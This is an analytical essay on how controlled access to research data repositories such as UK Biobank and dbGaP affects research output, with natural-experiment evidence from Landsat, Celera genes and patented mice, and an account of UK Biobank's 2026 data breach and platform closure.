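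UK Biobank's uniformity probably matters a lot, though the evidence is indirect. A team studying diabetes with UK Biobank gets data on half a million people who answered the same questions and had their blood tested in the same way. A team using dbGaP might combine eight studies that used different definitions of diabetes, measured different genetic variants and had separate consent terms. Federer's finding that most proposed uses combine datasets suggests that this work is common. It would be useful to know how much time dbGaP users spend making studies compatible before they can begin, because fragmentation would still cause that delay if NIH removed its access controls.

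Equal access for people outside the original team may also help. The scientists who collect data for an ordinary study can publish the most obvious findings before anyone else sees the data. NIH's older policy also gave them a period in which outside users could not publish first. In the 2014 survey of genetic epidemiologists, 56 percent did not think this period was long enough, so contributors evidently worried about competition. UK Biobank's staff get no such head start, so outside researchers can work on the obvious questions too.

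UK Biobank usually gives a company or university that funds tests on stored samples nine months of exclusive use before other approved researchers get the results. This is an exception to equal access, but it may increase research overall. UK Biobank has persuaded 14 drug companies to help fund protein measurements for all half a million participants, and other approved researchers will eventually be able to use them. The companies might have paid without the exclusive period, but it gives them a reason to act sooner than their competitors.

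The rule that researchers return new variables may also help. Several groups turned raw scans into measurements such as liver fat and the size of brain regions, which a heart specialist can use without knowing anything about image processing. A third of applicants in 2019 asked for measurements of this kind. We can be confident that the rule helps some researchers, but nobody has measured how many papers depend on returned results, so we don't know whether it explains much of the total.

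Scientists can also write UK Biobank papers without applying for access. Approved researchers have published summary statistics for thousands of traits, which list how strongly each genetic variant is associated with each trait across the whole group. These statistics contain no individual records, and anyone can download them. Papers that rely only on them add to the repository's apparent productivity, but they are evidence of how people use open data.

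### Formulaic papers

A large archive makes it easy to write a paper by choosing one possible cause and one disease and testing whether they are related. Suppose a researcher tests 200 features of people's diets against 50 diseases, which makes 10,000 pairs. If none of the relationships is real, about 500 will still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. She can publish the most interesting ones without mentioning the rest. AI makes this faster because it can write the code and the text.

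This has happened with the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), an American health survey whose data anyone can download. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified a surge of such papers. Aberystwyth University's *AI fuels surge in questionable health research, study warns* reports 190 in the first nine months of 2024, compared with four in all of 2014. Many examined a single factor in diseases with several causes, or did not correct for the number of statistical tests. In a commentary on the study, *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) say that similar manuscripts were overwhelming some journals.

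Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for the same pattern across 36 health and biomedical datasets. They searched titles and abstracts for each dataset's name, used the number of papers from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the numbers for 2023 to 2025, and flagged datasets whose 2025 total exceeded the forecast's 95 percent confidence interval. They then looked for repetitive titles and changes in where the authors worked.

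They flagged nine datasets, including UK Biobank. Together these produced 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Access | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | Open | 17.4 | Yes |
| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | Open | 5.6 | Yes |
| CHARLS (survey of older people in China) | By application | 2.9 | Yes |
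| NHANES | Open | 2.4 | Yes |
| UK Biobank | By application | 2.3 | Yes |
| MIMIC (intensive care records) | By credentials | 2.3 | Yes |
| dbGaP | By application | 1.9 | No |
| 1000 Genomes Project | Open | 1.2 | No |
| Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia | Open | 0.6 | No |

Papers on genomics in general, which the study used as a control, increased 1.4 times. If UK Biobank papers had grown at that rate, there would have been 39 percent fewer in 2025.

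That doesn't mean that 39 percent are worthless. The study did not read and grade individual papers, and its forecasting method could be a poor fit for a resource that was already growing quickly. The method is an ARIMA model, which predicts the next change in the number of papers from earlier changes:

Δyₜ = φΔyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

Here Δyₜ is the change in the number of papers from one year to the next, and φ is how much of the previous year's change carries over. The term ε is this year's unexpected change, and θ is how much of last year's unexpected change carries over. If φ is less than 1 and the model has no constant for steady growth, its predicted increases shrink over time. If φ were 0.5 and the first predicted increase were 600 papers, the next two would be 300 and 150.

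UK Biobank was adding data and projects throughout this period, so the number of papers could have exceeded such a forecast without anyone misusing the data. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that new data could explain some of the growth. The number of new projects also grew about 2.5 times between 2022 and 2025, slightly more than the number of papers did.

The titles provide fairly weak evidence against UK Biobank. The share of NHANES paper titles containing "association" rose from 26 to 41 percent, while the largest increase at UK Biobank was for "risk," from 28.5 to 32.5 percent. The next largest was for "plasma," from 0.3 to 3.8 percent, but we would expect more papers about plasma because UK Biobank released measurements of proteins in blood plasma to all its researchers in 2024.

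Other evidence is more worrying. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) describes warnings about low-quality papers that apply Mendelian randomization to UK Biobank data. This method uses genetic variants to investigate causes. If people with variants that raise cholesterol also have more heart disease, for example, cholesterol may be a cause. This can be excellent evidence, but a variant might affect the heart in some other way, and weak papers omit the biological reasoning behind their comparison.

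Researchers can do this type of analysis with published summary statistics, and Spick and colleagues say that papers in the surge typically used these open data. The gate may therefore have had no chance to stop the formulaic papers, because their authors did not need to go through it.

*Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) argues that repositories such as UK Biobank encourage thoughtful study design by requiring an application, while fully public datasets are more vulnerable to superficial use. This is reasonable in principle, since applying takes effort and researchers must explain their projects. But papers from UK Biobank and NHANES grew at almost the same rate, and CHARLS and MIMIC also require approval. Several fully open datasets showed no surge.

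The content of the data may matter more than how researchers get access to them. A survey with hundreds of simple variables and a long list of diseases offers thousands of variable-disease pairs to test. Cell-line data take more specialized knowledge to analyze, so they are less convenient for someone who wants to produce a paper in a week.

UK Biobank's review was not designed to prevent this, and a proposal to study how sleep relates to diabetes passes easily. Spick and colleagues recommend combining controlled access with preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they see the results. Preregistration would address the problem more directly than controlled access because readers could see how many tests a researcher had planned. Journals could also require it for papers that use open data, without anyone having to vet the data's users.

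Weak papers also harm people who do careful work with the same data. Some journals now automatically reject certain kinds of papers that use public health datasets. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidance to authors in *PLOS Medicine*, lists UK Biobank alongside NHANES. A researcher who waited months for UK Biobank's approval can still face the same suspicion from editors as someone who used data anyone can download.

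### Counting dbGaP's papers

dbGaP has a different counting problem. Some of the 2,000 or more publications that cite it each year probably come from scientists explaining where they deposited their own data. Those papers would exist without the repository. Other papers use data obtained through dbGaP and mention only the original study, so a search for "dbGaP" misses them.

NIH could produce a better count because it already requires investigators to report their publications each year when they renew access. Its new renewal form also lets them search for a paper and mark which datasets they used. If NIH published this information, we could see which studies lead to papers, how long the papers take, and how many approved projects produce none.

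### What researchers have found

Some of the best research with UK Biobank data answers questions that its founders probably never considered. Britain rationed sugar after the Second World War, and many of the volunteers were born around that time. Researchers used data on 60,000 of them and found that those who ate little sugar in early life had a lower risk of type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure in middle age. It would be unethical to restrict children's diets for an experiment and then wait 50 years for the results. Rationing had created a natural experiment, and researchers could use it because UK Biobank's access policy permits a wide range of research questions.

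The data have also contributed to research on how to treat disease. In 2025, researchers used participants' genetic data to help explain a rare and fatal inherited disease of small blood vessels. In people with the disease, one protein ends up in the wrong part of the cell and destroys DNA there. UK Biobank says this finding could lead to drugs for the disease, which currently has no treatment, although most potential drug targets never lead to medicines.

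Hospitals already use software developed on UK Biobank's heart scans in routine care, and some memory clinics in Britain's health service use brain-imaging techniques that came out of the project. UK Biobank also counts more than 750 patents that used its data, but a patent doesn't show that an invention works or that anyone uses it.

In another project, researchers trained an AI system on UK Biobank data to predict a person's chances of developing more than 1,000 diseases over the next 20 years. This required long medical histories for a very large number of people. But UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so a hospital would need to test the predictions on its own patients before relying on them.

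dbGaP's contributions are harder to point to because it usually provides one part of a larger analysis. Ramos and colleagues credit the six studies they examined with advances in the genetics of mental illness, diabetes and psoriasis, and in statistical methods. Of the projects that requested those data, 54 percent proposed to study the traits for which scientists had collected them. Another 26 percent were developing methods, and 17 percent wanted extra people to compare with their own patients.

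Using dbGaP data for comparison can save a lot of money. For example, a laboratory with DNA from 2,000 people with psoriasis could request suitable existing data instead of recruiting and testing 2,000 healthy people. If it finds a gene linked to the disease, readers will credit the laboratory and perhaps the patients. The paper may mention the repository only in the acknowledgments, even though the laboratory could not have afforded the study without it.

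## How research output changes when access becomes open

We can't tell from the counts of users and papers at dbGaP and UK Biobank how much more research there would have been if anyone could have used the data. But economists have studied how research changed when satellite images, gene sequences and laboratory mice became easier to get. In each case a company had restricted access for some years. None of these companies vetted projects the way a data access committee does, so how much each case can teach us about gated access depends on how similar its restrictions were.

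### Satellite images

Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972, and scientists compare images taken years apart to study changes such as deforestation. In 1985 the US government handed the program to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing their images. The government took the program back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

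*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimated how the 1995 change affected research. The study found about 24,000 publications from 1975 to 2005 that mentioned Landsat. Software matched place names in their titles and abstracts to blocks of land about 115 miles across, the area one image covers.

Clouds and technical faults left some blocks with far more usable images than others. Easier access should matter most where there are many usable images, so the study compared blocks that had more of them than the median block in 1985 with the remaining blocks, before and after 1995. As in the census center study, this comparison uses only changes over time, so lasting differences between blocks don't affect it.

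The number of papers on well-covered blocks tripled relative to blocks with few images. Highly cited papers rose sixfold, but that estimate is based on few papers, only about one per 500 blocks each year. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about half, so much of the growth must have come from blocks with several papers in the same year.

The worldwide growth of science in the 1990s, particularly in China, could have produced a similar pattern, but the result held when Nagaraj and colleagues left out Chinese blocks. Landsat papers also grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

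Most of the growth came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from countries that are not high-income. The next table compares papers by newcomers, which had no author who had used Landsat between 1985 and 1995, with papers that had at least one.

| After 1995 | Newcomers | Earlier users |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied for the first time | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| New words in abstracts | 26,632 | 13,348 |
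| New words per paper | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Journals new to Landsat research | 1,275 | 486 |

Newcomers wrote more papers, which explains part of the difference, but each of their papers was also 15 percent more likely to introduce a new place. They tended to study places closer to home. Researchers in China, for example, used Landsat to study a freshwater snail that spreads a parasitic disease in Sichuan, a subject Western scientists might never have thought to study.

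These figures on newcomers are weaker evidence than the threefold increase, because they cover only the period after 1995. People who enter a field late may look for places nobody has studied yet, whatever the images cost. Some of the new words could also be the names of those places.

Unlike gated data, Landsat images were available to anyone who could pay. A typical study of change in three places needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards. The fees that census centers charge outsiders are a similar obstacle. Landsat's ban on sharing was more like a gate's rules, since repositories also stop researchers from passing data to colleagues outside the project. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the lower price and how much from sharing.

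The images were still expensive after 1995, so the study compares very expensive access with less expensive access. The government made them free online only in 2008. According to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, downloads then rose substantially and scientific uses expanded rapidly. The difference between the 1985 terms and fully open access could therefore be more than threefold.

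### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each gene's sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and released a draft genome in 2001. The draft included 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of all known genes, that the public project had not yet sequenced. The public project had sequenced them all by 2003, so Celera controlled them for two years at most.

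Academics could view Celera's data on its website or order it on a free DVD, and they could publish their findings. But they first had to agree not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. For academics, access was like signing a repository's data agreement without needing a committee's approval.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

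That comparison exaggerates the effect of Celera's terms, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had written about each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, and then for the gene's location on the genome. This table gives the estimated losses as a percentage of the average for all genes:

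| Outcome by 2009 | Before these adjustments | Adjusted for earlier papers | Also adjusted for location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Any reported link to a trait | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Diagnostic test | 38% | 23% | 22% |

Williams summarizes the losses as 20 to 30 percent, but the adjusted estimates range from 12 percent, for the loss of papers, to 35 percent.

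A second test follows each gene over time:

outcomeᵍʸ = α + δᵍ + γʸ + β·Celeraᵍʸ + εᵍʸ

The outcome is, for example, the number of papers on gene g in year y. The variable Celera is 1 while only the company Celera has the gene's sequence and 0 once the sequence is public. As in the census center regression, δ and γ adjust for lasting differences between genes and for changes common to all genes in a year. The estimate of β was −0.109 papers a year, a loss equal to 45 percent of the average. This loss is much larger than the 12 to 15 percent in the table, partly because β measures the loss while the restriction lasted. The table covers nine years, and the genes were public for most of them.

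Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it became public, so the later group's extra one-year delay was close to random. Scientists soon published as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one. But years afterwards the later group still had fewer known links to traits, roughly as if it had permanently lost a year of research. This result is fairly tentative, because the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only in 2007 and 2008.

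Williams calculates from the unadjusted differences that Celera's terms led to about 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer diagnostic tests. The adjusted estimates imply a loss of about 440 to 550 papers.

Even the lower figure might overstate the loss to science as a whole, because a scientist put off by Celera's terms could have studied another gene. Celera may also have made the whole genome available sooner. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. If Celera would not have sequenced the genome without the chance to sell its data, letting it restrict access helped produce that data.

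The loss among academics is surprising, since they could use the data for free. Williams suggests that some were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist didn't know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to turn their research into a product later. Repositories with confusing terms could lose researchers in the same way, even if they approve everyone who applies.

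### Engineered mice

Medical researchers use mice with altered genes to study human diseases. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let researchers turn off a gene in only one organ. DuPont's license required researchers to report their progress every year and limited how they could share mice with colleagues. It also entitled DuPont to part of the revenue from any product they developed.

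NIH negotiated easier terms for academics using Cre-lox mice in 1998 and oncomice in 1999. Researchers could then get the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit supplier, by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

Scientists who create a new type of mouse describe it in a paper, and later users normally cite that paper. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used these citations to measure research with each mouse. They compared 130 papers on mice covered by DuPont's patents with 2,041 papers on other mice, whose access terms did not change. Most of these other mice were "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had a patent on the method of making them but never enforced it against researchers.

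Murray and colleagues found that easier access increased citations by 30 percent, after controlling for each paper's age and usual number of citations. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43 percent after that. Citations in high-impact journals rose by 41 percent, so the extra research does not seem to have been low quality.

They then separated citations that were new in some way from the rest. For example, an author counts as new if she had never been the senior author of a paper citing that mouse. The results for keywords and journals come from lecture slides by Aghion (2016), a coauthor of the study, in *Économie de la science*.

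| Type of citation | New to that mouse | Not new |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The keywords are the best evidence about new lines of research. If scientists had used a mouse only to study breast cancer, a paper using it to study kidney disease would add new keywords. New keywords became more common after 1999, while keywords already used with a mouse did not.

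Murray and colleagues explain this with a model in which academics choose what to work on. Let α be the chance that the scientist already working on an idea wants to take its obvious next step, and φ the chance that someone from another field would take it if she doesn't. The chance that anyone takes it is then:

α + (1 − α)φ

If α is 0.6 and outsiders have no access, φ is 0 and the chance is 60 percent. If access raises φ to 0.5, the chance rises to 80 percent. Outsiders may also bring questions of their own, which the formula leaves out.

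The results for newcomers need to be read with caution for two reasons. An author who is new to one mouse could have spent 20 years working with others, so the results are not only about people entering the field. Aghion also reports a stricter test that allows citations to DuPont's mice to follow their own long-term trend. In that test, citations grew an extra 5.2 percent a year after the change among new authors and 4.6 percent among returning authors. The difference is small, and the immediate jumps of 12 percent for new authors and 3 percent for returning authors were not significant. The test therefore supports the overall increase better than the claim that newcomers benefited most.

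In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no reduction in the creation of new mice. Easier access could have discouraged scientists from creating them, since scientists would have less control over the mice they made.

DuPont's license was more like a repository's gate than the other restrictions covered here, because researchers had to get permission, follow rules about sharing and report every year. They still had to fill in a form after NIH's agreements, so the study compares a burdensome gate with a light one. The 30 percent increase is also evidence, then, that repositories could get more research from their data without removing their gates.

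### Why gene patents had no measurable effect

If needing a license were what held researchers back, patents on human genes should have reduced research too. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) tested this by matching the gene sequences in US patent applications with later research and commercial investment. A simple comparison would have made patents seem to encourage research, because patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented.

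To avoid this problem, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so whether a gene gets a patent depends partly on which examiner handles it. With both methods, they found that gene patents had on average "no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation."

The most likely explanation is that a patent doesn't stop anyone from getting the information. The application discloses the gene's sequence, so a university scientist can read it and start work, and the owner would have to notice and sue to stop the work. By contrast, Celera made the data harder to obtain, and DuPont did the same with the mouse. Surveys that Williams cites also suggest that biomedical researchers change their projects when they can't get materials, data or software.

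The results for the two kinds of mice fit this explanation. The Jackson Laboratory had supplied oncomice since the early 1990s without requiring DuPont's license, but it did not supply Cre-lox mice until 1998. Citations then rose by 47 percent for Cre-lox mice and 27 percent for oncomice. The study included only 28 Cre-lox mice, so the difference could be due to chance.

Controlled-access repositories withhold the data itself, so they are more like the supply of Cre-lox mice than like a gene patent. The patent result is still a useful warning that a serious-sounding legal restriction can have little effect if researchers can easily work around it.

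### Genomic summary statistics

Genomics has its own example of NIH closing access to data and opening it again. When dbGaP began, anyone could download summary statistics, such as how common each genetic variant was among a study's patients. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that these statistics could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. For each variant j, their method calculates:

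Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

Y is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the person has zero, one or two copies of the variant. Pop is the variant's frequency in the general population, and M is its frequency in the study group. D is positive when the person's value is closer to the study group's frequency than to the general population's.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.30 in the population and 0.31 in the study, and the person has two copies. D is then 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01. One such result means nothing, but if the average over hundreds of thousands of variants is clearly above zero, the person was probably in the study. Someone trying this would already need the person's genetic data, but could learn that they belonged to, say, a group of patients with schizophrenia.

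NIH responded in 2008 by requiring researchers to apply for the statistics through the same process as for individual records. In 2018, after a decade of debate about the size of the risk, it reopened most of them but kept controls on those from studies that the submitting institutions considered particularly sensitive.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how use of the statistics changed when they went from open to controlled access, or when they went back. This could have been an ideal natural experiment, because both changes affected the same data. It would be difficult to do well now, because many research groups posted summary statistics on their own websites during those ten years, so a scientist who couldn't get them from dbGaP could often find similar ones elsewhere. The studies that stayed controlled after 2018 are also a poor comparison group, because they concern more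 sensitive subjects.

Comparisons between open and controlled genomic datasets are also unreliable. About a thousand researchers used the Parkinson's disease data that an American repository posted openly in 2006, while Federer's figures imply an average of about 103 requests for each dbGaP dataset. These counts differ about tenfold, but one request can cover a whole team. If the average team had four people, the difference in users would be less than threefold. The Parkinson's data were also among the first of their kind, so they would probably have attracted unusual interest under any access rules.

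A fair comparison would need datasets of similar size, age and subject that differ only in their access rules. No such comparison appears to exist for genomic data, so we can't say how much research dbGaP's gate has prevented.

### The size and type of loss

The other studies give a rough idea of how large a loss is possible. To compare them, we can express research output under the restriction as a percentage of output with easier access. For example, if easier access increased output by 30 percent, output under the restriction was 1 ÷ 1.30, or about 77 percent, of output with easier access.

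| Input | Output under the restriction | What researchers still faced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat images | About 33% | $2,500 per image |
| Engineered mice | 77% (70% in later years) | A short form and a small fee |
| Celera's genes | 65–88% | Nothing |
| Patented genes | About 100% | Not applicable |

The range is too wide to provide an estimate for any particular repository. The Landsat figure probably reflects high prices more than vetting, and the patent figure is for a restriction that researchers could often ignore. The mice and Celera's genes are closer to a repository's data, and for them the restriction reduced research by roughly an eighth to a third. A gate could reduce it by more if it excludes many people altogether, which neither DuPont nor Celera did to academics, or by less if applying is quick and free.

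These percentages may also overstate the loss, because researchers can switch to other data, genes or mice. The Landsat and mouse percentages are also biased toward understating it, because access was still not completely open afterwards.

The Landsat and mouse evidence both suggest that restricting access reduces newcomers' output more than returning researchers', though this is less certain than the effect on total output. If newcomers would write 60 papers and returning researchers 40 with easier access, a gate with the effects found in the main mouse results would reduce those numbers to about 43 and 35. The total would fall by about a fifth, and newcomers would account for more than three-quarters of the missing papers.

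Newcomers lose more from gated access because they have to get approval before they can find out whether an idea is any good. A biologist with an idea that would take a week to test and has a one-in-ten chance of working might try it if the data are open. She is much less likely to try it if she first has to spend months getting approval. A colleague who already has the data could test the same idea in a week, but may never think of it.

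A gate can therefore narrow the range of research without much reducing the number of papers. Established researchers can keep publishing on familiar questions, and a growing count of papers like UK Biobank's would not show which questions were missing. Repositories could check for this narrowing by repeating the mouse study's keyword analysis on their own publications. If first-time users introduce many more new topics than returning users do, making first applications easier would probably broaden research more than speeding up renewals would.

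## Leaks, suspensions and withdrawn access

Approved researchers promise to keep the data secure, use them only for their own project and delete them when it ends, and the repository has to check whether they do. UK Biobank didn't check this well enough, and after a breach in April 2026 it closed its platform to everyone. In the United States, agencies have withdrawn access from researchers who had broken no rules.

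### How repositories enforce their rules

UK Biobank's contract forbids a researcher's institution from selling the data or passing them to anyone outside the project. Each institution must report every year that it is following the contract and that everyone using the data has registered. UK Biobank staff compare a project's publications with its approved application and ask about any authors who never registered. Researchers must complete training before they use the platform. The company that runs the platform reports unusual downloads, but only after they happen.

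These checks are best at catching people who aren't trying to hide anything. UK Biobank will probably contact a biologist who was approved to study diabetes but publishes a paper on depression. If someone sells the data and publishes nothing, there is no paper to compare with the approved project. The yearly reports are limited by what the institution knows, so a hospital that doesn't know a student is using a colleague's account will report that everything is in order. An Oversight Committee that UK Biobank set up after the breach nonetheless called these reports a "real-time mechanism" for oversight.

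The main penalty is losing access, and it can apply to a whole institution. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had not taken enough care with the data. Collective penalties give universities a reason to supervise their staff, but they also stop the projects of researchers who did nothing wrong.

The US census centers can threaten much heavier penalties. Someone with Special Sworn Status who discloses confidential records faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. American prosecutors can reach the centers' researchers, who must live in the United States, but UK Biobank's users are spread around the world. Britain's data protection regulator has asked the charity for information to find out whether an outsider committed a crime in the 2026 case, but the regulator would struggle to enforce British law against a student in China.

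### Participant data in public code

Some UK Biobank users uploaded participants' data along with the code that journals ask them to publish, apparently by accident. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022 and found more cases as more journals encouraged researchers to share code, especially in 2025. It has since introduced data security training, a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it, and daily automated searches of the websites where researchers post code.

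*The Guardian* reported on these leaks on March 14, 2026. A volunteer gave the newspaper some details of her health, and its reporters matched them to UK Biobank data. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in a message that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality," because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. Collins added that the charity had seen no evidence in 14 years that anyone had identified a volunteer against their will.

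Collins is right that the files contained no names and that a stranger would need matching information from elsewhere to identify a volunteer. But a relative, an employer or a former partner may already know when someone had an operation, and could use that to find the rest of that person's record. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since anyone who secretly identified a volunteer would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The Oversight Committee later acknowledged "a lack of hard evidence" about the size of this risk.

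The campaign group medConfidential was much harsher in its *consolidated biobank questions* (2026), arguing that UK Biobank had "lost control of their dataset," had no effective way to contact the researchers who had published records, and was resorting to legal requests to the companies hosting those records. It also asked how earlier assurances to the charity's board could have been true.

UK Biobank still controlled the data on its platform in the sense that it could shut everyone out. For the copies it had already sent out, medConfidential's description was fairly accurate. Taking a file off a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

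### The listings on Xianyu

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a secondhand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either analysis help or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

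The first listing advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnoses. The seller sent screenshots of a small part of the data. Staff confirmed that the data was real and used the project's own participant numbers to trace the screenshots to the Second Xiangya Hospital. They traced another listing to Tongji Hospital. Each hospital said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account and taken the data off the platform. The platform let users download their research results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

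The screenshot in the remaining listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the project's leader obtained the seller's dataset, it had come from a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals linked to the screenshots and the Tongji dataset, although it may reconsider the bans on the two linked to this screenshot.

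UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. That is possible, since Alibaba removed the listings quickly, but the sellers could supply data. A company working for UK Biobank obtained participant data from one of them, and the project leader in Beijing obtained a dataset from another. The Oversight Committee acknowledged that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said and that UK Biobank could check little of it independently.

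The independent risk expert who advised the committee pointed out that UK Biobank's own monitoring had not detected any of the listings. The charity might never have known about them without the email.

### How the closure unfolded

UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request. It told researchers it expected to reopen it "in the first part of May," but the closure lasted much longer.

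| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 14, 2026 | UK Biobank receives the anonymous email |
| April 17 | It writes to three Chinese institutions and notifies the data protection regulator |
| April 20 | It asks the UK government for help in getting the listings removed |
| April 21 | The full board learns of the breach |
| April 23 | UK Biobank closes the platform, and a minister tells Parliament |
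| April 28 | It begins emailing participants |
| June 4 | It publishes the Oversight Committee's report |
| July 2 | The government publishes guidance on protecting human genomic data |
| September 14 | Researchers are still waiting for the reopening planned for that month |
| October 22 | Collins announces that the platform has passed an outside security check but still needs government approval |
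| November 13 | Caixin reports that the platform will reopen in stages |
| Mid-November | UK Biobank is still not accepting new applications |
| November 26 | University of Manchester invites users to a December meeting about the staged reopening |

In mid-November, UK Biobank was giving priority to researchers with ongoing projects and aimed to reopen applications in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

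A researcher who has followed every rule may still not regain access immediately. UK Biobank requires her whole institution to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects. If a colleague in another department never confirmed that he had deleted his files, she may have to wait while the university finds him.

### What the closure cost researchers

UK Biobank told 28,582 researchers by email that it was closing the platform. Nearly 5,000 people had been using it each month, which is a better estimate of how many had to stop work immediately. The charity also terminated the analyses that were running, but promised not to charge for them.

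Researchers told UK Biobank about missed or threatened deadlines for theses, conferences and externally funded projects. Academic and company scientists raised similar concerns privately with senior staff. By May 7, UK Biobank had received only 97 support requests about the breach and the closure, but that count is a poor measure of the harm, because many researchers would have seen no point in complaining about a closure that had already been announced and couldn't be quickly reversed.

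UK Biobank acknowledged "serious consequences for researchers" in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*. In *A message for researchers*, Collins promised to extend projects and computing credits at no cost. When Caixin's article appeared on November 13, the platform had been closed for 204 days, longer than the six-month extension Collins later offered. An extension also can't move a university's deadline for a doctoral thesis or pay a postdoctoral researcher whose contract has run out.

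The closure also stopped new projects from starting. UK Biobank had 1,391 new projects in 2025, or about 116 a month. If that rate had continued, seven months of closure delayed about 800 projects. Some researchers will wait, but others will switch to different data or lose the student who was going to do the work.

Nobody has yet measured how many papers the closure delayed or prevented. Counting the papers published in 2026 won't answer this, because many rely on analyses finished earlier. A better test would compare projects that depended on the platform with the roughly 1,200 that still held downloaded data in April and could probably keep working. This would give UK Biobank a natural experiment, which it has lacked, but the two groups would need careful matching because projects with downloads are older and closer to publication.

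### The nine recommendations

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted all of them:

1. Tell the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of UK Biobank's own systems.
4. Review the whole access process, including monitoring and penalties.
5. Create a security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
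6. Remove downloaded data from researchers' computers as far as possible, and audit some of them to check.
7. Prevent anyone from downloading participants' records from the platform.
8. Commission research into the risk that someone could identify participants, including with new AI models.
9. Review how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The committee found that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data, that executives took too long to inform the board, and that the charity took too long to inform participants. But the review was largely internal. The chair of UK Biobank's audit and risk committee led it, the chair of the access committee was a member, and the charity's general counsel served as secretary. Someone with no role in the old system might have asked harder questions about why UK Biobank had left such an obvious gap.

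The seventh recommendation addresses that gap most directly. UK Biobank already listed the loss or exposure of data as its highest strategic risk. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check what researchers took out. Yet it continued to offer other health records there without that check.

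UK Biobank wanted to automate the checks because it estimated that doing them by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year, the total would be £4 million, or a little over £1,000 for each of roughly 3,800 projects. That would double the lowest standard fee, which works out at £1,000 a year, and add about a third to the highest. The charity had good reason to avoid this expense, but £1,000 per project is less than a typical postdoctoral researcher earns in a month, and the closure lasted more than six months.

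A month after the committee's report, the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on how institutions should make such data available to approved users. It focuses on the "Five Safes," a framework for judging whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. UK Biobank already used this framework, but it interpreted "safe outputs" as a review of researchers' publications, which did not cover the files they downloaded.

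### Reactions to UK Biobank's handling of the breach

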